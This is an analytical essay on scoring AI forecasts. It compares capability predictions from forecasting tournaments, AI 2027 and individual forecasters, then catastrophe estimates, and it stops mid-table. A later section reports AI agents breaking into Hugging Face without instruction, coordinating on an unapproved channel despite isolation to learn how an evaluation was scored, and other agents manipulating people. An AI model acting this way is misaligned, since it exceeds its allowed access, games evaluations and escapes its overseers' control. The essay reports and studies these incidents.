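Comparing members with non-members at a single moment can't separate selection from expertise, because both would produce the same gap. A better test would be to record people's forecasts when they first apply to an AI safety course or fellowship, and again a year or two later. If the gap already exists when they apply and hardly changes, selection is the better explanation. If it appears as they learn, either they have found good evidence or their new friends have influenced them.

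Random admission would help with the first part of that problem. Many programmes have more qualified applicants than places, so the organizers could choose among them by lottery and then follow both those admitted and those rejected. Everyone in the lottery wanted to join, so any later difference between the groups comes from what happened in the programme. To separate learning from conformity, the researchers would also have to ask members which facts had changed their minds and test whether members forecast related events better than the rejected applicants.

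| Test | Result that favours selection | Result that favours expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Measure forecasts at entry and again later | The gap is there on the first day and stays the same | The gap opens with study, and accuracy improves with it |
| Pay randomly chosen people to study both sides for a month | They end up near the public's forecasts | They end up near the community's forecasts |
| Offer non-respondents much more money to take a survey | The reluctant give clearly lower forecasts of harm | Their answers match those of the first respondents |
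| Record the forecasts of people who leave | Leavers were less worried than those who stayed | Leavers and stayers had similar forecasts |
| Score everyone on resolved questions | Members make repeated errors in one direction | Members make smaller errors than others |

The test with paid newcomers comes closest to the comparison AI Impacts had in mind, with a random group that becomes well informed. It would be expensive, and the choice of reading material could determine the result, so sceptics and members of the community would have to agree on the material in advance. Offering people more money to respond would cost much less. To estimate how much non-response matters, AI Impacts has suggested paying some people far more than $50, and the organizers of the next survey could do this with a few hundred of the invitations.

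## Scoring forecasts of AI capability

Scoring forecasts on resolved questions is the easiest way to separate expertise from selection, and enough questions about AI capability have now resolved to begin.

### Rules for a fair score

Scorers should fix the questions before anyone knows the answers, because choosing them later can change the result. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) covers "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five and counted one hit, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The low hit rate may partly reflect how the forecasts were chosen, since the loudest predictions in any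 field tend to be the most extreme. The list also provides little evidence about the AI-risk community, because three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies, and Hinton made his forecast about radiologists years before he began warning about AI.

Scoring also needs a rule for describing results. In September 2025, a reader of *AI 2027* posted *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), which put the world about one month behind the scenario ("weeks, not months"). Another reader pointed out that the scenario had appeared in April and the predictions were for August, so a delay of a month or more meant progress was 20 to 25 percent slower than forecast. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is more useful because a month's error on a four-month forecast could grow to a year's error on a four-year one.

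Scores also need a baseline, which can be other people's forecasts or a simple rule that requires no expertise, such as "nothing will change" or "the recent trend will continue". A forecaster who can't beat those rules has added nothing to them, however impressive her reasoning. Readers should also know who graded the forecasts, especially when the outcome is an estimate rather than a public fact.

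### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament meets these conditions better than anything else from before the recent boom. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in some risk to humanity. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated with people of their own type, then debated in mixed groups before submitting new forecasts.

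By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
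| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. The two scores are close even though the experts gave the event almost four times the probability, because the Brier score barely distinguishes between badly wrong forecasts. The gap is clearer in log-odds, which are −3.75 for the superforecasters and −2.36 for the experts. If no AI had won gold by then, the scores would have been about 0.0005 and 0.007, so the superforecasters' extra confidence could have improved their score by only about 0.007.

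These four questions provide less evidence than four independent questions would, because all four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly. A forecaster who missed that development would get all four wrong.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field had nearly identical accuracy. The experts were more accurate on AI but not overall, possibly in part because their forecasts on some climate questions were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

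The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This fits AI Impacts' argument that people who are optimistic about a technology go to work on it. That optimism made their forecasts less accurate in climate technology and more accurate, though still far off, in AI. A good record in one fast-moving field therefore can't prove that its specialists have insight, since optimism alone would have produced some of the same success.

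Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat "no change" and trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. On the Olympiad question, however, "no change" would have done very badly, with a Brier score of 1. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which gave weak evidence that it beat "no change" but not that it beat trend extrapolation. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than the individual forecasters, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

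The tournament's "domain experts" typically worked in a university department, research laboratory or think tank on one of its subjects, which included nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some surely had ties to the AI-risk community, but 24.6 percent is not the community's score. The tournament also does not settle anything about harm, because accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-run risk.

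### Forecasts made in 2025

The AI 2025 survey also used questions that its organizers fixed in advance. Participants predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions with the results. The figures for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

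| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% |

This is a decent record, with errors in both directions, but the near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath owes much to timing. The best score was 2 percent until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 percent. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among participants who answered before the announcement. Those who answered a few weeks later did much better, and comparing the two groups without their dates would make this look like a difference in skill.

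The same respondents did worse on money. They predicted about half the combined revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys the same people repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, alongside superforecasters and a sample of the public. Its working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reported that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of claims by the heads of AI companies that superintelligence was imminent.

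So far the panel has tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it forecast METR's 80 percent time horizon. This is the length of the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI completes four times out of five. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

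The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that METR's horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80 percent horizon keeps up with that general trend, it will grow from 3.1 hours to eight in about five months (log₂(8/3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings), and both forecast dates are far too late.

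The superforecasters no longer predict the slowest AI progress among the specialist groups. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts do. Assuming AGI arrives this century, they expect it in 2047, while the experts expect it in 2050. Whatever made the superforecasters underestimate AI in 2022 was therefore not a fixed trait.

Some of the panel's questions will be hard to score. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, finds new cures for cancer and outcompetes any human software engineer. A reader objected that the organizers had misreported the answers. Even without that dispute, the scenario will be hard to resolve if only part of it comes true.

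### A community member's own forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a member of the AI-risk community, joined the panel in August 2025 and answered the same questions as everyone else. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It scored 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23 percent for the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. AI reached 53 percent at the end of 2025.

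In his October 2026 review, Todd counts five formal forecasts, of which three fell within his stated range and two were much too slow. He did well on the time horizon, predicting six hours for the end of 2026 when most panellists said three. His only forecast that may prove too high is his median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by then, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

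Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When performance improves at a steady proportional rate, going from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a low score can climb very fast once it leaves the bottom.

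Neither mistake is the kind that selection should cause. Someone who had absorbed his community's excitement would have predicted progress even faster than the fast trend. Five rushed forecasts by one person are a small sample. Todd also chose which of his earlier, informal claims to grade, though he did publish the ones that embarrass him.

In his overall ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders mostly expected it too early. He suggests that what the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18, which is a large error in percentage terms, up to a factor of three, but a small one in calendar time. Safety researchers have not simply repeated the leaders' dates. Redwood Research, for example, gave a 6 percent chance that Anthropic's "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027.

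### The surprise in mathematics

Nearly everyone underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for a feat such as solving Navier–Stokes was about 2054. The solution came 21 months after the survey. We can estimate how surprising this was using a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next period given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate is constant and the median wait is 29.5 years, the yearly rate is ln 2/29.5, or about 2.3 percent, and the chance of a solution within the first 21 months is 4 percent.

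The expert panel's median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly, that is roughly 6 percent a year and 13 percent by the end of 2027, compared with Todd's 7 percent by the same date. The panel's conditions were easier to meet, and many panellists probably thought the later years more likely than the early ones. Even so, on this question there is no sign that Todd, a prominent member of the AI-risk community, foresaw more than the experts did.

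Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Anyone who lists enthusiasts' failed predictions should also list sceptics' failed predictions, including Marcus's dismissal of this forecast.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, in the scenario a leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, which is a pace of roughly one third. The group's average across categories of prediction was about 0.65.

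| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The last row comes from Todd, and the others come from the project's own grading. The scenario predicted growth that was too fast for software tests and valuation, and too slow for revenue, by a growing margin. The time horizon had two grades because the original graph was drawn incorrectly. Progress was at 66 percent of the published curve but 104 percent of the curve the model should have produced. A strict scorer would use the published curve, since that is what readers saw.

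The worst result was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up a company's own software research. Second Thoughts, a blog by an outside critic, pointed out that uplift was running at only 17 percent of the predicted pace and that the respectable overall figure depended on benchmarks and data centres. This objection is serious because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and plenty of computing power without that speed-up would lead to a different outcome. Kokotajlo replied that nobody can observe uplift directly and that most of the shortfall came from a revised starting point. After writing the scenario, the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in April 2025.

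At 65 percent of the pace, the 1.75 years between publication and the start of 2027 become 1.75/0.65 ≈ 2.7 years, so the takeover of coding described in the story would begin around the end of 2027. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of the pace to 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, the same calculation gives mid-2027.

Part of that rise may come from a change in which predictions were graded. Between the two rounds, the AI Futures Project removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, among them the bad miss on SWE-bench. It also removed predictions about computing power for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace, so the net effect is unclear. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for tracking the current pace of progress but is wrong for judging how good the forecast was, so the two uses need separate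 numbers.

In the August review, Kokotajlo and his colleagues conceded other misses. The story has China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but as far as they could tell, nothing like that had happened. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure this, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* replied that their impression came from the sort of people who react to AI news, and that he trusted the survey more. They agreed that outsiders should trust the survey over their impression.

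In November, however, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario may therefore be too slow on uplift, the measure on which critics had had the most reason to call it too fast. Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model, then less than three months old, had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance.

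The word "may" is necessary because the estimate covers one company, its range is wide, and the technology writer Ramez Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. Naam also compares the forecasts with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. Extrapolating METR's measurements gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make that figure about 12 minutes.

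The comparison mixes different kinds of task. Benchmarks consist of well-defined problems that a computer can mark, whereas office work includes vague requests and some that nobody could fulfil. *AI 2027* used METR's benchmark for its time-horizon forecasts, so Naam's data can't show that those forecasts were wrong. The data do suggest that benchmark performance is a less reliable guide to real research ability than the scenario assumes, which matters for all the events it predicts that haven't happened yet.

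### A slower forecast by a partner

In 2025 the forecasting company FutureSearch used the same models as Kokotajlo and Lifland to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer but faster and more cheaply. Its median was 2032, while the scenario's authors gave dates between 2027 and 2030. FutureSearch expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government interference to slow progress. In April 2026 it moved its median to 2031.

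No such coder had arrived by then, so this contest remains open. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) instead lists resemblances between the story and the news, some of them striking. The scenario has an AI that becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview's hacking skills in much the same way. Other resemblances are loose, such as the one between "AI safety sympathizers" losing their positions inside a company in the story and the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic as a whole. A long scenario contains hundreds of details, and a reader looking for matches will find some. *AI 2027 Update* admits that it has no way to measure how many details were right.

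Survivorship bias causes a similar problem for Kokotajlo's most admired forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story that he published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten judged that someone who missed the date on it could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. The story anticipated heavy investment, a boom in products built on language models that did not quite work, and arguments over whether the models understood anything. This record is impressive and counts in Kokotajlo's favour, but people remember the forecast because it did well. Any community would look gifted if readers saw only its successful forecasts, and nobody has graded a full set of the scenarios that members of the AI-risk community wrote in 2021.

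### Does the community expect capability too early?

The charge was true at the start. Around 2001, Yudkowsky's institute expected to build an AI beyond human ability sometime between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Nothing close to it existed by any of those dates. The institute was a small group forecasting the success of its own project, and it was too optimistic, as such groups often are.

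AI researchers outside the community did better in the next decade, partly because they were answering more modest questions. In 2016, 352 of them predicted dates for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the results after ChatGPT appeared and concluded that the researchers as a whole had been "just right". Milestones in games and robotics had tended to arrive later than they expected, and those in language sooner.

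*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises an old suspicion about such surveys, that AGI always seems to be 15 to 25 years away. The distance to the researchers' median date fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, whereas it would have stayed constant if this were the whole explanation. The latest distance is within the 15-to-25-year range, and only later surveys can show whether it stays there. The experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gave even odds to dates around 2040 to 2050, which no longer look early.

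By 2020 the community's best-known forecast erred the other way. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of AI safety, estimated when training an AI that could transform the economy would become affordable. Her median was about 2050. Her model assumed algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year. According to a retrospective quoted in the LessWrong comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the real figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, 30 percent growth multiplies efficiency by 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7 and 200 percent growth by 3⁵ = 243, a 65-fold difference. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten had long suspected forecasters of choosing early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI, but now thought the bias had run in the opposite direction.

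Public forecasters made a similar mistake at about that time. Open Philanthropy scored a cash-prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

The best recent support for the charge comes from early 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which could have meant AI completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. Progress did speed up, with horizons doubling about every 135 days instead of every 185 the year before, but it did not jump to that level. *AI 2027* dates from the same few months, and its forecasts for that year were also too fast on most measures. By August, Todd was making forecasts that turned out much too slow, and a year later the *AI 2027* team apparently was too.

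The errors changed direction, which a constant bias towards early dates would not explain. The forecasters seem instead to have extrapolated from recent experience. They became excited when new models impressed them, and lowered their expectations after a slow summer, just before progress accelerated. Outsiders made larger errors over the same period, nearly always by expecting slower progress than occurred.

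A group that always predicts rapid change may eventually be right without any forecasting skill, so a better test is whether the group correctly predicted what would *not* change. The evidence on this is thin but favourable. Todd expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by 2026, and there has been none. *AI 2027* predicted that agents in 2025 would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, which its authors grade as broadly accurate.

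The most important forecasts, of when AI will be able to replace the best human researchers, have not yet resolved. The community's forecasts of benchmark results and revenue have scored well, which makes its dates for such AI more credible, but Naam and other critics expect the trend to fail at the step from tests to autonomous research.

### Insiders as graders

Most of these grades come from people with a stake in them. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and FutureSearch contributed to the scenario's forecasts. Scott Alexander, who praised Kokotajlo's 2021 story on Astral Codex Ten and wrote the Asterisk article, co-wrote *AI 2027*. Todd graded his own forecasts. METR's measurements are not wholly independent either, since Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on *AI 2027*'s timeline forecasts, co-wrote METR's November report.

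How much this matters depends on the question. Olympiad medals and the leading companies' revenue can be checked without relying on the AI-risk community's judgment, so insiders can influence only which of these questions get attention. They have far more influence over the results for uplift, where one forecaster's estimate serves as the outcome for another's prediction, and over the choice of averages. In February, averaging over the 15 individual predictions would have given *AI 2027* a mean of 75 percent or a median of 84 percent instead of 65 percent. Lifland and his coauthors preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. That choice made their forecasts look less accurate, but a slower pace also suited Lifland, whose own dates were later than the scenario's.

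An outside grader could remove much of the doubt in a few days. The AI Futures Project has published its predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet, so anyone can restore the questions it dropped in August, apply the same averaging rule to both dates, and see how much of the improvement remains.

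## Scoring forecasts of AI harm and catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe combines a forecast of capability with several judgments that benchmarks can't test. For AI to kill everyone, someone must build a very powerful system, the system must pursue goals that conflict with human survival, people must fail to correct it in time, and it must win the struggle that follows. Suppose one forecaster gives these steps probabilities of 90, 50, 50 and 50 percent, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. Her probability of extinction is then about 11 percent. A colleague who gives 90, 10, 10 and 10 percent arrives at 0.09 percent. The two could have identical records in forecasting AI capability and still differ by a factor of 125 on extinction.

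In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The sceptics and the worried participants gave similar median chances, 90 and 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outthink humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. But the median chance they gave of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by that date was 0.12 percent among the sceptics and 20 percent among the worried participants.

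The Forecasting Research Institute also found no statistically significant correlation in its larger 2022 tournament between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and any of their estimates of long-run risk. This is a weak test because few of the questions concerned AI. The next large batch resolves in 2030. For now, a good short-range record gives no reason to trust either a high or a low estimate of extinction risk.

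### Catastrophe estimates by group

| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

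The rows describe different events, and the lower two are broader because they include outcomes in which people lose control of their future without dying. Forecasts also vary widely within each group. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave estimates from 0.25 to 12 percent.

The superforecasters' low figure partly reflects their views on how capable AI will become. When the organizers asked them to assume that AGI or something equally transformative would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI more than quadrupled, to about 1 percent, but was still lower than the experts' estimate.

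Two findings in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggest that these numbers reflect more than knowledge of AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, where AI expertise is of little help. A worried temperament would produce this pattern, although people may also see real links between the dangers. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts, across all its subjects, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts' medians are partly the community's own opinion.

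Participants in the same tournament who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This is weak evidence for the low estimates, because knowing what a crowd thinks is useful only if the crowd is right. However, a reader of the announcement reported that several forecasters and groups with outstanding results in a separate yearly contest had higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He conceded that he had only a handful of cases and might have noticed them because he agreed with them.

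### How the format of a question changes the answer

When the tournament's organizers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When they asked for odds instead, the median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The two medians differ by 13.6 in log-odds, compared with 5.3 between the sceptics (0.12 percent) and the worried participants (20 percent) in the 2023 study.

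One explanation is that people who think an event is possible but very unlikely choose a number that sounds small. On a percentage scale, that is usually 1 or 5. Odds remind them of lotteries, where a small chance is one in millions. The two versions of the question also gave different examples of probabilities, which may have caused some of the change.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had opinions on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but even a smaller effect could be large. One reader replied that if the format moved experts by only a few factors of ten, a well-known figure of 2 percent could have been 1 in 50,000. The experts may also have anchored on the tournament's background reading on AI, which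 listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 percent.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment on the AI-risk community, whose members nearly always share their forecasts as percentages. It would be easy to ask half the people at a conference for a percentage and the other half for odds.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2023 study to find out why informed people disagree so much. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all of them experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned group. The organizers chose people because they disagreed, so the groups' forecasts of 20 and 0.12 percent do not represent the views of typical experts and superforecasters.

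The participants read, talked and forecast for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. An "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

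The organizers then asked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer, on average, to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

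The figure is small partly for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction, because she would already have moved it. The institute illustrates this with a worried forecaster who starts at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of some reassuring event. If the event happens, her estimate falls to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7 percent. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is her starting estimate of 25 percent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7).

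Most of the study's questions run until 2030, and the organizers have not yet published any scores, but recent events bear on the METR question. The sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, so the events of 2026 should have made them more worried. The concerned participants would be reassured if years of further progress passed without such abilities appearing.

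The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group. Much of the dispute is thus about speed, and it comes from general assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

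### Four warnings against the record

Forecasts of smaller harms can be scored sooner. The sample here is four well-known warnings, about the language model GPT-2, the 2024 elections, biological weapons and hacking. They were not chosen at random. None came with a probability, so Brier scores cannot be calculated.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" such as fake news articles, impersonation and spam. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The warning was a false alarm for GPT-2 itself. The delay is unlikely to explain the lack of harm, because two researchers had published their own copy of the full model in August. But OpenAI had written that it was not sure the decision was right, and the abuses it listed became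 common once better models arrived.

Warnings about AI and elections came mostly from outside the AI-risk community. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and said their spread "may undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments". The fear of a flood of AI fakes was largely wrong for 2024. A robocall did use a fake Joe Biden voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. But after the year's major elections, Meta reported that AI content had made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated on elections, politics and social topics. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote after allegations of a covert TikTok campaign. This fits the forum's warning, but the case did not centre on fake videos.

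In October 2023, a group around the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt predicted that releasing the weights (the internal numbers) of more capable future models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic viruses. The group set no date, so the prediction can't fail. In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate committee there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" for large-scale biological attacks. His statement covered AI systems in general, not just those with open weights. The evidence on capability partly supports him. In May 2025, Anthropic put a new model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out this kind of help. As for harm, the period ended in July 2026 without a publicly known mass-casualty attack of this kind.

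The warning about hacking has been the most accurate. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by researchers from several institutions, including OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, predicted that within about five years AI would let attackers act on a large scale without losing effectiveness. Little of this was visible by 2023. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organizations, a few of which succeeded. The report predicted the harm correctly but placed it roughly three years too early.

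These warnings usually identified a real kind of misuse, but their predicted dates were too early and they were poor guides to how bad it would be.

### Harms that did occur

The 2018 report was mainly about people using AI to attack other people. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack of several days that the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 700 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

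Safety researchers had long predicted that AI systems would break rules to reach their goals, and many sceptics had dismissed the idea as science fiction. The agents' break-in to another company's computers supports the researchers' prediction. The break-in is alarming, but it is weaker evidence for forecasts of AI takeover, because METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation was scored.

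The incident was also not the only one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book appeared, reports that OpenAI's agents had begun breaking loose inside the company in May, and that Anthropic's agents manipulated people in a similar incident. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien have an obvious interest in presenting the year as confirmation of their book. METR's investigators, who include Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, have ties to the same community. But OpenAI and Hugging Face published their own accounts, so the basic facts do not depend on the community's reports.

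Forecasts of extinction don't cover other harms from AI. For example, several families have sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. A community can correctly predict that AI will do damage but fail to predict where much of the early damage occurs.

### What a quiet year shows

Most forecasts of catastrophe will not resolve soon. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, but gave no date (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent covers a decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Eli Lifland wrote in November 2026 that he was "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months, but he gave no probability.

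Two other warnings from that month give both a probability and a time frame. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of an AI takeover looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who wrote of "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year misaligned AI would stop people "going about life normally".

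If the predicted event has not happened by November 2027, that will count against the forecast, by an amount that depends on how high the stated risk was. Suppose a reader finds two views equally believable, one putting the risk at 20 percent a year and the other at 0.1 percent. A year without the event has an 80 percent chance under the first view and a 99.9 percent chance under the second, so after one such year the odds between them are 80 to 99.9, or about 44:56. After five such years they are 0.8⁵ to 0.999⁵, or about 25:75. The table shows how much confidence remains in the higher-risk view for several levels of risk, each compared with 0.1 percent and starting from even odds.

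| Yearly risk in the worried view | After 1 quiet year | After 5 | After 10 |
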